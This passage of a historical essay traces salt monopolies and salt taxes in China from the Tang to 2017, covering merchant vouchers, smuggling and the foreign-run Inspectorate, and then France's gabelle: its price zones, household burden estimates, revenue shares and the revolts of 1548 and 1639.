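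The dates suggest that the salt monopoly was not enough to cause the revolt by itself. The monopoly was 117 years old when Huang took up arms, and the great price rise of 788 was 87 years in the past. Famine is the obvious candidate for why the revolt came in the 870s, since a farmer with no grain will follow an army that feeds him. However, famine alone does not explain ten years of war, because hungry crowds usually scatter once they have emptied the local granary.

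The monopoly could have contributed to the rebellion by angering people or by producing men who knew how to fight the government. The evidence for these two claims differs, though people often treat them as one.

Salt was expensive everywhere the monopoly reached, and the debts that Yokoyama describes gave villagers a reason to hate the merchants. But Huang Chao's recorded rhetoric was about unfair taxes and cruel officials in general. Smuggling also reduced resentment, because it gave poor people cheaper salt and won the smugglers friends among their customers. The anger may have been greatest in places that smugglers did not reach. Starving people may not have cared more about salt than about the grain tax, which officials could still demand after a failed harvest.

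The case that the salt monopoly contributed to the rebellion's organisation is stronger. A salt smuggler needed carriers and weapons, and he had to know the back roads across several prefectures and the people along them who would hide him. Wang had all this when the famine came, unlike the rest of the countryside. Without the tax there would have been no price gap, and so no smuggling bands for him to lead. However, this argument rests mainly on the backgrounds of two leaders. Nobody knows how many of their followers had ever carried salt, and once famine refugees and deserters joined, smugglers can only have been a small minority. Official historians also had some reason to stress a rebel's disreputable trade.

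Military weakness better explains why the rebellion lasted. The governors had little interest in a quick victory that would strengthen the court, and commanders and whole units changed sides. The *New Book of Tang* records looting by government troops and muddled planning at court as well as rebel atrocities. Salt accounted for some of this weakness, since a governor who kept salt profits could maintain an army that did not depend on the emperor. But the governors' independence dated from the war against An Lushan and predated the monopoly. The court also lost much of its remaining salt revenue because governors seized the works during the rebellion, so that loss cannot have caused the rebellion.

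Soldiers could start a rebellion without smugglers. In 868 a garrison in the far south mutinied after the court kept it there beyond its promised term. It marched home to Xuzhou, where its revolt, led by an officer named Pang Xun, drew in large numbers of peasants. Given the famine and the state of the army, a major rising in the 870s was likely even without the salt monopoly. The monopoly probably made the rising more dangerous by supplying a leader who already had armed followers and knew how to keep them moving.

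The salt tax also helped the dynasty survive the century before the rebellion. Without salt money, Liu Yan could not have reopened the canal as he did, and the court might have lost its remaining authority to the governors much sooner. It lost that authority in 907, when Zhu Quanzhong deposed the last Tang emperor. Zhu, a former general of Huang Chao, had defected to the government and become its most powerful governor, and by then he controlled the two northern salt lakes.

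## Salt merchants, smugglers and foreign creditors in China from the Song to 1949

The Song dynasty, which took power in 960, kept Liu Yan's practice of selling salt wholesale to merchants in some regions and ran its own transport and shops in others. It also used salt to borrow. In the 980s the Khitan, who ruled the lands to the north, raided the frontier, where the court struggled to feed its troops. From 985 officials asked merchants to haul grain and fodder there and paid them with vouchers.

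### Paying for the army in salt

*Salt and State* (Chien 2004), a translation of the salt chapters of the Song official history, describes how merchants exchanged grain for vouchers. A merchant delivered his grain to a frontier post, where officials valued it, added an allowance for the distance he had come, and wrote him a voucher. He could redeem the voucher at the capital for cash or exchange it for government goods such as tea and incense. The most attractive of these goods was salt from the lake at Xiezhou, in present-day Shanxi, where workers dried the brine in the sun.

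Merchants supplied grain that the army ate long before the treasury delivered any salt in return, so they were lending to the state. The monopoly made these loans possible. Lake salt cost very little to make, and a promise to deliver it was valuable only because nobody else could legally sell salt there for less.

The system's weak point was the rate at which officials exchanged salt for merchants' goods. In the early 1040s, when the Song were at war with the north-western state of Xi Xia, frontier officials accepted timber, iron, tiles and glue as well as grain. For two wooden beams assessed at 1,000 cash, a merchant received a mat of 220 catties of salt (about 140 kilos), which works out at less than 5 cash a catty. The state normally sold salt for about 40 cash a catty, so the mat would bring him some 8,800 cash. Even if transport took half of that, he was left with more than four times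 the assessed value of his beams. The assessment itself was often too high because merchants colluded with the clerks.

Fan Xiang, an official from the region, ended the barter in 1048. Merchants now paid 4,800 cash for a voucher worth 200 catties of salt, and local governments used the money to buy grain near the frontier. The state thus received 24 cash a catty. The merchant could sell the salt for 35 to 40 cash a catty, which left him 2,200 to 3,200 cash per voucher for transport, delays and profit. He was still giving the state credit, since he paid before he collected the salt, but nobody had to estimate the value of goods such as beams. By 1056 officials reckoned that the income could cover as much as 80 per cent of frontier expenses. Two years later Fan Xiang set up an office in the capital with a reserve of 200,000 strings of cash to keep the price of vouchers steady.

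### When the vouchers outran the salt

The Song went back to paying for some supplies with vouchers in the 1070s, and frontier offices issued far too many. Each office gained all the grain that its extra vouchers bought, while the fall in their value hurt everyone who held vouchers. A government review in 1075 reported that when the state could not buy back the surplus, the vouchers lost value and grain became more expensive. The army then presumably needed even more vouchers to buy the same amount of food.

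The review proposed a limit of 2.2 million strings a year, equal to actual salt sales in the two north-western circuits. The offices ignored it, and in 1076 the emperor ordered his censors to impeach the officials responsible. The price of a mat of salt, once 6 strings, fell to little more than 2, merchants stopped bringing grain, and the frontier stores ran down. Between the winter of 1077 and the end of 1080, officials issued vouchers for more than 1.77 million mats while the lake produced 1.175 million, so about a third of the vouchers were not backed by new salt.

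Cai Jing, who dominated the government in the early twelfth century, used the merchants' dependence to raise money. The state kept issuing new series of vouchers and charged holders a fee to exchange their old ones. A merchant typically paid three times before he received any salt, and if he ran out of money first, he lost everything he had paid. By the mid-1110s the bureau that sold the vouchers was taking in 40 million strings a year, compared with salt revenue of about 9 million in the 1050s. Chien quotes a critic's complaint that old vouchers "turn into waste paper". The state was in effect defaulting on part of its debt every few months, which worked only while merchants still hoped to make money. When they gave up, the government had to offer them new privileges.

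Peasants also became unwilling creditors. Officials used to advance salt each spring to families who raised silkworms and take silk in return after the harvest. From about 1041 they stopped handing out the salt but still demanded payment. On the coast, the state was supposed to pay salt makers half their money before they began work and half on delivery. By the Southern Song (1127–1279), when the dynasty had lost the north, officials often paid late or not at all. Huang Zhen, an official himself, counted at least twenty-two deductions from a single payment. Unpaid salt makers sold to smugglers to survive.

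Smugglers had plenty of customers because their salt was cheaper. Around the 1060s, buyers of official salt in the Huai region, on the coast north of the Yangtze, usually got less than a full catty for 47 cash, while smugglers sold a catty and a half for 20. Smuggled salt was also cleaner, because the conscripts who carried government salt stole some of it and replaced it with sand. In the 1070s the official Lu Bing exiled more than 12,000 people for salt offences, but the trade continued.

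### Zhang Shicheng

The Mongol Yuan dynasty conquered the Song in 1279 and kept the salt monopoly. In 1353 Zhang Shicheng led the second great rising to come out of the salt trade, after Huang Chao's. He came from a saltworks on the Huai coast, where he and his three brothers carried government salt by boat and sold some illegally. According to the *History of Ming*, an official history from the eighteenth century, rich families bought his salt, insulted him and sometimes refused to pay, and a guard named Qiu Yi bullied him. Zhang gathered his brothers and about eighteen men, killed the guard, burned the rich families' houses, and went to the neighbouring saltworks to recruit. The salt workers there, worn down by heavy labour duties, made him their leader.

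Zhang soon took Taizhou and then Gaoyou, a town on the Grand Canal, and proclaimed his own kingdom. Late in 1354 the Yuan chief minister, Toghto, besieged Gaoyou with a very large army. Toghto's rivals at court persuaded the emperor to dismiss him before the town fell, and the army broke up. Zhang captured Suzhou in 1356 and held some of the richest land in China for a decade. Zhu Yuanzhang, the rebel who founded the Ming dynasty in 1368, took Suzhou from him in 1367.

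Salt explains more of this revolt than of Huang Chao's, because Zhang's first recruits were men from the saltworks with grievances against the people who ran them. The monopoly had gathered poor workers in a few places and legally barred them from leaving their occupation, which made them easy to recruit. However, it was Zhu, not Zhang, who overthrew the Yuan. Zhu came out of a much wider rebellion, which labourers repairing the banks of the Yellow River had joined two years before Zhang's revolt.

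### The closed register of 1617

The Ming again paid merchants in salt for supplying the frontier, and again issued certificates for more salt than the saltworks could produce. Merchants waited years for their salt, and some left their claims to their heirs. In 1617 the government settled these debts in Lianghuai, the district on both sides of the Huai river. An official named Yuan Shizhen sorted the holders of unredeemed certificates into ten groups. Each year nine groups traded on new certificates while one group worked off its old ones, so that every group would have a turn within ten years.

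In return for waiting, the merchants on the register received a permanent right to trade, which they could pass to their sons. Nobody else could join. The state thus paid its creditors with a monopoly instead of money. The arrangement began as a way to clear a backlog and became the normal way of selling salt for more than two centuries.

The Qing dynasty, which took China in 1644, kept the arrangement. Each certificate let a merchant buy a fixed weight of salt at the works, carry it by a set route and sell it in a set territory. Each territory had an annual quota. Lianghuai was the largest of the eleven districts, and its territory reached up the Yangtze into provinces hundreds of kilometres from the sea. The merchants resembled tax farmers, except that they never had to bid for a new lease.

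Many of the richest salt merchants came from Huizhou, a mountainous area with little good farmland. Wu writes in *Luxurious Networks* that these Huizhou merchants paid half of the state's salt revenue in the eighteenth century. The historian Ping-ti Ho estimated in 1954 that the Lianghuai merchants together made a profit of about 5 million taels (ounces of silver) a year in the second half of the century. He also counted more than 36 million taels that they contributed to the throne between 1738 and 1804 for purposes such as wars and flood repairs. That is over half a million taels a year, or roughly a tenth of their profit.

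These payments were nominally gifts, but because the emperor could take away a merchant's territory, they look more like a second charge for the privilege, at a rate no law fixed. The Qing emperors placed their personal bondservants in the leading salt offices, which made it easier to request payments. The head merchants also bought hardwood and supervised craftsmen to make furniture for the Qianlong emperor, and built gardens for his southern tours, some of which he praised in verse. In exchange the court granted honours and semi-official status, which merchants who had not passed the civil service examinations had few other ways to get.

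### Why smuggled salt won, and what Tao Zhu changed

The system worked well for the treasury until about 1800. Then revenue fell, most of the old merchant families went bankrupt, and smugglers came to supply half of Lianghuai's customers. In the 1980 thesis *The Chʻing salt monopoly*, Sokoloff blames the steadily rising price of legal salt and a fast-growing population of poor peasants who could not afford it.

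The sales territories made smuggling worse. A village at the far edge of the Lianghuai zone might lie much closer to another district's saltworks, yet it could legally buy only salt shipped up the Yangtze, with charges added along the way. Neighbouring villages under the same emperor could therefore face very different prices. Smugglers were known in Chinese slang as "owls" because they moved their boats at night, and the poorly paid salt police often lived on their bribes.

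Licensed merchants also smuggled salt. Frog in a Well (2007), a history blog discussing Madeleine Zelin's book on the salt industry, notes that they were the best placed to smuggle because they had the capital. A merchant with a certificate for one cargo could load extra bags, sell them at the full legal price and keep the money he should have paid in tax.

Once half the customers had left the legal market, the treasury would have had to double the tax on each remaining kilo to collect the same sum, which would have driven away still more customers. Smuggling also strengthened the secret societies, which recruited many members from among the smugglers and sometimes rebelled.

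Tao Zhu, the governor-general responsible for the region, replaced the hereditary merchants in northern Lianghuai with a ticket system in about 1832. Anyone who paid the tax could buy a ticket to sell a given quantity of salt. This let in small traders, who had no hereditary shares to pay for and no old debts to recover from customers. Legal salt became cheap enough to compete with smuggled salt.

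Historians disagree about how much the reform achieved. Thomas Metzger cited it as proof that capable Qing officials could adapt the monopoly to new conditions. Sokoloff calls it essentially a failure, because the ticket system eventually brought back the hereditary monopolies it had replaced. They may disagree less than it appears, since Metzger's study of Lianghuai covers 1740 to 1840, ending only eight years after the reform, and good early results could have been followed by bad ones. A government short of money had a motive to favour ticket holders who would pay in advance, and those holders would naturally ask for a permanent right in return, as the Ming merchants had.

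Sokoloff's broader objection, which is harder to answer, is that salt could yield a large revenue only at a price that made smuggling worthwhile, whoever sold it. He suggests shifting part of the burden to the land tax. Qing officials instead mostly changed who sold the salt, and *The Salt Industry of China, 1644–1911* counts six systems of control, from certificates and tickets to a salt tax combined with the head tax. In 1877 Ding Baozhen, the governor-general of Sichuan, proposed that the state run the wholesale shipping.

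### A salt tax run for foreign banks

The Qing fell in 1911–12, and the provinces stopped sending taxes to Beijing. Yuan Shikai, the general who became president of the new Republic, needed money to consolidate the dynasty's debts and to fight his Republican opponents in the south. In 1913 a group of foreign banks arranged the Reorganisation Loan of £25 million. Earlier lenders had a claim on the customs revenue, so the banks asked for the salt tax as security. They also insisted on a new body to collect it, the Sino-Foreign Salt Inspectorate.

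Foreign creditors had imposed similar arrangements on Egypt, Persia and the Ottoman Empire, where they had taken over the salt tax. The bonds for the Chinese loan paid 5 per cent interest on their face value, but China received only 84 per cent of that value, about £21 million, so the true rate was nearly 6 per cent.

The Inspectorate's first chief was Sir Richard Dane, who had spent his career in the Indian Civil Service and had been India's first commissioner of excise and salt. Strauss (2023), in *From Colonial India to Semi-Colonial Republican China*, describes him as energetic, short-tempered and ignorant of the Chinese language and Chinese salt customs. He brought the British Indian method of taxing salt at the source, which he summed up as one tax at the yard and free trade thereafter. In much of China, officials had collected charges on the same salt at the works, in transit and at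 the point of sale, so villages far inland paid the most.

Dane's rules for the staff probably mattered as much as his tax policy. A foreign and a Chinese official shared each of the forty or so senior posts, and both had to sign the accounts. After the first hiring, nearly all the Chinese staff entered at the bottom by open examination. They earned far more than other civil servants, moved to a new district every few years, and lost their jobs at once if caught taking bribes. The Inspectorate standardised the size of salt bags and checked the roofs of its depots, because rain could ruin the stock.

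It also gained more power than its founders had planned. Dane claimed the right to collect the tax himself and pay the banks directly, with any surplus going to Beijing. Collections reached roughly 60 million Chinese dollars in 1914, over four times the annual interest on the loan. The surplus became a main source of income for a succession of weak governments in Beijing. In the 1930s salt was the second-largest source of central revenue, after the customs, and it held up better in a slump because people went on buying salt.

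The Inspectorate never got rid of all the merchant monopolies, and warlords sometimes robbed its offices at gunpoint. The Inspectorate took over the salt police in name in the early 1930s, but in practice they remained separate.

### Efficiency and sovereignty

The main argument against the Inspectorate is that a government accountable to foreign banks was collecting a tax on food from Chinese people who had no say in it. Yuan used the loan to crush the southern Republicans, who had opposed it, and future taxpayers had to repay it. Because the surplus went to whichever government held Beijing, the Inspectorate also gave warlords another reason to fight over the capital.

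The best evidence in the Inspectorate's favour is that its opponents revived and copied it. When the Guomindang, the nationalist party, conquered the country in 1927–28, it closed the Inspectorate's offices as a relic of imperialism. Its finance officials soon found that they needed the money, and in 1928 they revived the organisation under their own ministry. In 1932 they copied its examinations, staff rotation and single tax for a new excise service. This suggests that the method could work without foreign control, although it may have needed foreign control to start. A purely Chinese salt office in Beijing, which existed alongside the Inspectorate, declined because it had no field offices, could not collect the tax itself and had no separate funds to pay its officers. In 1913 the banks' insistence protected Dane's staff from ordinary political interference, and a Chinese ministry probably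 could not have protected its own.

Better collection also hurt the poor. On the North China plain, peasants scraped salt from alkaline soil and sold it to get through bad years. Earlier governments had mostly left them alone, but the Guomindang tried to tax this "earth salt". Efficient inspectors could take away income that families had been able to live on because earlier inspectors were lazy or corrupt. Some 15,000 people marched against the tax in Hua county in May 1933, and 20,000 in Dongming two months later. Strauss notes that the protests won the Communists some local support but finds no evidence that salt played an important part in their coming to power.

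The Communists disbanded the Inspectorate as they took the country in 1948–49, and a remnant went on running saltworks in Taiwan. On the mainland, the new government took full control of the saltworks and set the price of salt through the economic plan, so it could collect revenue from salt without calling it a tax.

Decades later the monopoly's main public purpose was to supply iodised salt, which prevents goitre and protects children's mental development. It still had police, and the economist Viard writes that China created a special salt force in 1994, which at one point had 25,000 officers. In 2002 the authorities broke up a syndicate that had carried uniodised salt by train and truck from Shandong to Sichuan and sold it as the official product. In November 2014 the government announced that it would open the trade and free salt prices from 2016. The reform took effect in January 2017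 and allowed existing producers to sell directly across the country at prices they chose, though they still needed a state licence.

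## The French gabelle: prices, zones and compulsory purchase

Salt prices differed between neighbouring sales territories under the Qing, but they differed far more in France. In 1781 a minot of salt, the standard measure of about 49 kilos, cost about 60 livres in Paris and about 2 livres in Brittany. The *gabelle* accounted for nearly all of the difference.

*La question fiscale du sel au temps de Louis XIV* (Lormant, 2007), a study focused on Lorraine, traces the word *gabelle* to the Arabic *qabala*. Medieval officials used it for taxes on many goods, including wine, cloth and wheat. It came to mean the salt tax after Philip VI set up royal salt stores in 1342 and Charles V regulated their sales in 1366. Louis XIV codified the rules in 1680.

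Kings taxed salt before 1342, since the Crown admitted in an ordinance of 1318 that people disliked the tax. Accounts of its beginnings conflict. Giommoni and Loumeau (2022), in *Taxation with a Grain of Salt*, credit Philip IV with a temporary salt tax in 1246, but he was born in 1268. The dates here follow the mapping study by Davoine and colleagues, who start from the acts of 1342 and 1366. Lormant puts the tax at 25 per cent of the merchant's price in 1360, 300 per cent in the fifteenth century and 2,000 per cent in the eighteenth.

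### Six zones

Provinces joined the kingdom at different times, and many kept the rights they already had. By the middle of the sixteenth century this had produced six salt zones. Davoine and colleagues take the prices below from a map that the finance minister Jacques Necker published in 1781. The figures for salt use are Lormant's and date from shortly before the Revolution.

| Zone | Where | Rules | Average price, livres a minot (range) | Salt used per head, kilos a year |
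|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandes Gabelles | Twelve provinces around Paris | State monopoly with compulsory purchase | 59 (55–62) | 4.4 |
| Petites Gabelles | South-east and Languedoc | State monopoly | 30 (9–58) | 5.8 |
| Saltern areas | Lorraine, Alsace, Franche-Comté | Local salt at regulated prices | 23 (12.5–36) | 6.9 |
| Quarter-boiling area | Part of Normandy | Salt makers gave the king a quarter of their output | 13 | 9.5 |
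| Redeemed provinces | South-west | Provinces had bought out the tax | 9 (6.5–10) | 8.8 |
| Exempt provinces | Brittany, Artois, Flanders, Béarn and others | No gabelle | 5 (1.5–7.5) | No figure |

Giommoni, Loumeau and Tabellini (2025), in *Extractive Taxation and the French Revolution*, trace the border between the redeemed provinces and the high-tax region to the military line at the end of the Hundred Years' War in 1453. They describe the low tax as a concession to people who had long lived under English rule. Davoine and colleagues date the exemption to 1549, after a revolt, and say the provinces paid lump sums for it. Both accounts can be right if the border is about a century older than the exemption.

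Most of the exempt provinces joined France through treaties or dynastic unions. Brittany joined the kingdom in 1532 and kept its freedom from the salt tax, and France gained Artois by the Treaty of the Pyrenees in 1659. The crown also acquired the provinces of the Petites Gabelles separately, buying Dauphiné in 1349, inheriting Provence in 1481 and taking Roussillon by the 1659 treaty. Their salt prices in 1781 were 31, 25 and 18 livres respectively.

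In the quarter-boiling area, salt makers boiled salty water from the coast. The crown tried to withdraw the area's privileges in 1639 but gave up after a revolt. Giommoni and colleagues report that officials tried to limit smuggling by drawing the area's border at the distance they thought a horseman could ride from the bay of Mont-Saint-Michel.

The saltern areas came under French control late, Franche-Comté becoming French by treaty in 1678 and Lorraine passing under French control after the Treaty of Vienna in 1736. Lorraine's dukes already had a salt monopoly and had restricted sales to their own shops in 1597. According to Lormant, French tax farmers later made the people of Lorraine buy fixed quantities, so compulsory purchase spread beyond the Grandes Gabelles.

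People in Lorraine lived beside the saltworks but paid more for salt than foreigners did. In 1746 a *muid* (544 litres) cost 131 livres in Lorraine and 50 livres when sold for delivery to Switzerland, and the exported salt was finer. The markup rule probably explains the difference, since Swiss cantons could buy from other saltworks if the price rose, while households in Lorraine legally could not.

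The zones also show roughly how demand responded to price. People in the redeemed provinces used twice as much salt as those in the Grandes Gabelles and paid about a seventh of the price, which implies a price elasticity a little under 0.4. The true figure may be lower, because smuggled salt counts as consumption in the province where the smuggler bought it. Giommoni and colleagues cite a much lower estimate of 3.5 to 4 kilos a head in the low-tax regions and conclude that consumption differed little across the border. Their figure may exclude salt for livestock and curing.

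### What made up the high price

Tax made up 84 per cent of the price in the Grandes Gabelles and transport 13 per cent. Of a price of 60 livres, about 50 went to the king and his tax farmers, 8 to moving the salt and 2 to making it. The Breton price was therefore close to the cost of production.

Davoine and colleagues estimate that in 1665 a minot cost about 1.6 livres more for every 100 kilometres it travelled overland and about 0.6 livres more by river. That year the stores paid an average of 3.7 livres a minot, about a tenth of the price they charged. The later figure for transport is a good deal higher, perhaps because it includes storage and handling.

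Giommoni and colleagues report that in 1662 a minot of salt in Paris had a wholesale price of 4.5 livres and a consumer price of a little over 42. The ordinance of 1680 fixed the basic prices, and most later increases were surcharges that applied across the high-tax region. The main exception was Burgundy, where the provincial assembly added 10 livres a minot to pay for public works, giving the province the highest average price in the kingdom by 1781.

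Poor families often paid more than the official price because they bought by the pound from licensed resellers. In 1789 the people of Moulignon, a parish near Paris, complained that they paid 14 *sous* a pound while Bretons paid half a sou, and that the salt was often full of dirt and ash. A minot weighed 100 pounds, so their price came to 70 livres a minot, about 10 more than the store charged.

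### The salt store and the duty to buy

Households in the Grandes Gabelles belonged to the district of a *grenier à sel*, a royal salt store. An official called the *grenetier* bought the salt, checked its quality and sold it. He worked with a comptroller, a clerk, a prosecutor and a measurer. The store also served as a court for salt offences.

The most detailed record of this network is an atlas that the Sansons, the royal mapmaker's family, produced in 1665 from an inquiry by Louis XIV's minister Colbert. Davoine and colleagues compared its maps with a later survey of France and assigned each of 15,829 parishes to its salt district. They found 249 districts covering about a third of the kingdom. Parishes were on average 13 kilometres from their store, so a villager could walk there and back in a day.

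Besides the legal minimum of one minot a year for every fourteen people over eight, households had to buy salt in proportion to the pigs they owned, according to Lormant. The law also forbade them to resell their compulsory salt or keep large stocks. These rules probably made smuggling easier to detect, because an inspector could compare the bacon in a kitchen with the family's purchases.

The atlas shows how unevenly the crown applied the duty. Salt districts came in three kinds:

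| Type of store | Districts in 1665 | What households had to do | Average price, livres a minot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory-sale | 108 | Accept delivery of an assigned quantity on a fixed date and pay for it | 43 |
| Voluntary-sale | 86 | Buy the minimum, at any time in the year | 39 for this and the next type together |
| Free-sale, in Burgundy | 28 | Nothing | Lowest of the three |

Another 27 districts were depots or border control zones, for which the atlas gives no sales. At the compulsory-sale stores, officials delivered about one minot for every twelve taxpayers on average, somewhat more than the general rule required. Households there could buy extra salt at about 41 livres, less than they paid for the compulsory salt. The stricter stores were concentrated on the borders with Brittany and Artois. In the southern Bourbonnais, where salt cost 62 livres on one side of the border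 and 51 on the other, the crown left the voluntary system in place.

The privilege of *franc-salé*, or free salt, covered judges of the high courts, royal officers, certain lords, soldiers and the destitute. In Lorraine, hospitals and religious houses also received it, and workers at the saltworks took part of their wages in salt. Giommoni and colleagues write that the clergy and nobility were exempt or had preferential treatment, but Davoine and colleagues find that most nobles and clergy did pay, which was unusual for a French tax. At the compulsory-sale stores, these groups did not have to buy an assigned quantity, but they paid the ordinary price for whatever they bought.

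Davoine and colleagues suggest that the lack of competitors let the tax farmers charge high prices. The lack of competitors explains less after the 1680 ordinance fixed basic prices, because the farmers could then raise their profit mainly by buying salt more cheaply, selling more of it or catching more smugglers. In 1789 the gabelle brought in about 58.6 million livres, according to Lormant. Necker's figures imply that the Grandes Gabelles, with about a third of the population, supplied nearly four-fifths of the salt revenue. That would be roughly 5.5 livres per person there and less than 1 livre elsewhere.

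### One household on each side of the Breton border

The 1665 atlas implies an average of 3.3 taxpayers per household. At one minot for every fourteen people, a household of that size had to buy 11.6 kilos of salt a year. In the late eighteenth century, a minot cost about 58 livres in Anjou and Maine and about 2 livres in neighbouring Brittany. Davoine and colleagues use an income of 160 livres a year for a farm labourer's household in 1788, or 0.58 livres a day over 275 working days.

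| | Anjou or Maine | Brittany |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a minot | 58 livres | 2 livres |
| Cost of 11.6 kilos | 13.7 livres | 0.5 livres |
| Share of yearly income | 8.5% | 0.3% |
| Days of work | 23 or 24 | Less than 1 |

If the household belonged to a compulsory-sale store that delivered a minot for every twelve taxpayers, it would pay about 16 livres, or a tenth of its income. Another 10 kilos for curing meat would cost nearly 12 livres. The Breton family could buy those 10 kilos for less than half a livre.

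### Why estimates of the burden differ

Published estimates of the household burden in the high-tax region range from about 5 to 13 per cent of income. Davoine and colleagues calculate it for 1665 as

burden = S(p − c) / (H × w × d × n)

where S is the salt sold, p the legal price, c what the store paid for the salt, H the number of households, w the daily wage, d the days worked in a year (275) and n the number of earners in a household (one). This is how they reach their average of 6.4 per cent, which includes voluntary purchases as well as compulsory ones.

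The average burden of 6.4 per cent of a year's income was about 15.5 livres, at an average wage of 0.88 livres a day. As with a head tax, the share of income varied widely. The same sum was 11.9 per cent of a farm labourer's income and 1.6 per cent of the income of nobles, clergy and wealthy townspeople. For farm labourers in compulsory-sale districts, the share was as high as 13.8 per cent.

These figures assume that rich and poor households bought the same amount of salt. If labourers cured less meat than the rich, their burden was lower than 11.9 per cent. But even a labourer's household that bought only the compulsory 11.6 kilos would have paid about 9 livres in tax, or 7 per cent of its income, at the compulsory-sale price of 1665.

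The 5 per cent estimate for ordinary peasant households comes from Davoine and colleagues' paper on tax enforcement. They take it from a 2024 version of the mapping study, so the difference between 5 and 6.4 per cent probably reflects a revision of the same calculation. The 5 per cent estimate is hard to reconcile with the later result for farm labourers, who paid about twice as much.

Giommoni and colleagues, citing the historian Michel Morineau, report that the average household paid 13 per cent of its income in the high-tax area and 2.5 per cent in the low-tax area. According to the mapping study, Morineau's 13 per cent is for a family of weavers in Abbeville around 1700. Abbeville had a compulsory-sale store and weavers were poor, so the figure is plausible for them but too high for the average household. The mapping study's own estimate for building labourers in such districts is 12.2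 per cent.

The 2.5 per cent figure depends on which low-tax area is meant. If the labourer earned 160 livres and bought the legal minimum, salt would cost about 1.3 per cent of income in the redeemed provinces and 4.5 per cent in the Petites Gabelles.

All these estimates rely on limited evidence about incomes. For 1665, Davoine and colleagues have wages for only three occupations, and they infer the rest from incomes in 1788. If wives and children also earned wages, the burden was lighter than estimated. The burden on farm workers probably grew during the eighteenth century, as the salt tax rose and real wages fell.

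### How much of the king's revenue came from salt

Estimates of salt's share of revenue range from 12 to 25 per cent. Davoine and colleagues' mapping study gives up to 25 per cent of tax revenue. Their enforcement paper gives a peak of about 20 per cent of state revenue in the seventeenth century and about 15 per cent in the eighteenth. Giommoni and colleagues give 12 per cent in the tax's early years and 22 per cent in 1780.

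Estimates of the salt tax's share differ partly because some are shares of all taxes and others are shares of all royal revenue. Giommoni and colleagues put taxes at about 80 per cent of royal revenue, so a quarter of all taxes is a fifth of all revenue. The date also matters, because other taxes grew faster than the salt tax in the last decades before the Revolution, which reduced its share even while the price of salt was rising.

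Estimates also depend on which zones they include. In 1789 the Grandes Gabelles supplied about 13 per cent of state revenue and the Petites Gabelles about 6 per cent, according to the mapping study. Their combined share of about 18 per cent falls between the late eighteenth-century estimates of 15 and 22. None of this fully reconciles the two sets of estimates, but salt probably supplied between a seventh and a fifth of royal revenue for most of the century.

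### Did the tax hold back local development?

Giommoni and Loumeau compare municipalities just inside the high-tax region with those just outside it. They use the borders with the quarter-boiling area, the redeemed provinces and the saltern areas, and exclude those that followed old administrative divisions, such as Brittany's. A sudden difference at the line would be the effect of the tax if the two sides were otherwise alike, and they have similar soils, altitudes, distances to rivers and access to Roman roads.

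Population density was higher on the low-tax side just after the tax ended, and it still is. Incomes there are also higher now, and fewer households are poor. These differences disappeared in a test that moved the borders by up to 40 kilometres in either direction.

The weak point is the assumption that only the salt tax changed at these borders. Davoine and colleagues warn that the edge of the Grandes Gabelles often followed other boundaries. Only 6 per cent of salt boundaries coincide exactly with those of the *bailliages*, the local royal court districts, but 66 per cent of the outer border lies within 500 metres of a *bailliage* boundary. The 66 per cent figure may overstate the problem for Giommoni and Loumeau's study, because it includes stretches they left out and compares salt districts of 1665 with court districts of 1789. Another doubt is that land on opposite sides of the 1453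 line, a military frontier, may have suffered differently in the war.

Their second test deals with some of this. Using online family trees that cover more than 47 million people, they estimated population density every 25 years from 1400 to 1900. Density was similar on the two sides before the salt tax divided them and diverged afterwards, which a permanent difference in soil or law would not explain. However, the crown had made the tax permanent in the fourteenth century, so "before" must mean before rates differed at the border, not before there was any tax. The family trees also include only people who left records that someone later looked up, and those records may survive better on one side of a border than on the other.

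Giommoni and Loumeau find that people moved from the high-tax side of the border to the low-tax side, and that births rose on the low-tax side relative to the other. This migration limits what the border comparison can show about France as a whole. When a family crosses the border to escape the tax, the population gap between the two sides grows by two families, although the country has lost none. The study is therefore better evidence that the salt tax changed where people lived than that it made the kingdom poorer.

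## Smuggling, revolt and the end of the gabelle

Some families escaped the high price of salt by moving across a border. People took up arms against the price in the south-west in 1548 and in Normandy in 1639, and both regions kept a low rate of salt tax until the Revolution.

### Two lost revolts that kept salt cheap

In the early 1540s Francis I tried to put the whole kingdom under one salt regime. The south-west, which had paid a lighter duty, got royal salt stores and mounted officers who searched for untaxed salt. Peasants in Angoumois and Saintonge rebelled in 1548. Bands of several thousand, known as the *Pitauds*, hunted down salt officers and occupied towns such as Saintes and Cognac. In August the revolt spread to Bordeaux, where a crowd killed the king's lieutenant, Tristan de Moneins, and, according to chroniclers, covered his corpse with salt.

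Henry II, who had become king the year before, sent an army under Anne de Montmorency. Montmorency entered Bordeaux in October, put more than a hundred people to death and took away the city's privileges. But in September 1549 Henry withdrew the salt stores from the region in return for 450,000 livres, and in 1553 the provinces paid about 1.2 million more to be rid of what remained of the tax. According to Lormant (2004), in *Faux saunage et délits transfrontaliers à la fin du XVIIIe siècle en Lorraine*, the provinces used the troubles of the century to buy themselves out.

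The revolt does not fully explain the end of the gabelle in these provinces, because they paid to be rid of it. The crown was at war with England in 1549, and a lump sum arrived sooner than tax revenue. But the revolt had shown how many soldiers would be needed to collect the tax, which probably made Henry more willing to sell the exemption.

In 1639, four years into a war with Spain, Louis XIII's ministers planned to abolish the quarter-boiling regime around the bay of Mont-Saint-Michel and put the area under the full gabelle. This would have raised the price of salt and ruined many of the people who made it there. In July a crowd in Avranches killed an official because they wrongly believed he had come to impose the change. The rebels became known as the *Nu-pieds*, the barefoot, probably after the salt workers on the beach. They issued orders in the name of a General Jean Nu-pieds, who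 seems never to have existed, and attacked tax collectors for four months. Colonel Jean de Gassion's troops crushed them at Avranches at the end of November, and the chancellor, Pierre Séguier, came to Normandy to oversee the punishments. The crown still dropped its plan, and in 1781 salt in the area cost less than a quarter of the average price in the high-tax region.

The army defeated both revolts, but the treasury still backed down each time. Both regions made their own salt, so enforcing the full gabelle would have required guards at every marsh and boiling hut as well as on the roads, and the king wanted his troops elsewhere.

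Some revolts failed. The crown introduced a salt tax in Roussillon in 1661, two years after acquiring the province. Mountain fighters known as the *Angelets* resisted it on and off until the mid-1670s and lost.

The concessions of 1549 and 1639 brought peace to the two regions, but they also left cheap salt near people who had to pay the full price. Most of the later violence over salt took place along the borders between the cheap and full-price areas.

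### Who carried the salt

At late eighteenth-century prices, a man who carried 20 kilos of salt from Brittany into Anjou avoided about 23 livres in tax, some forty days' wages for a farm labourer. The smuggler and his customers could share the saving.

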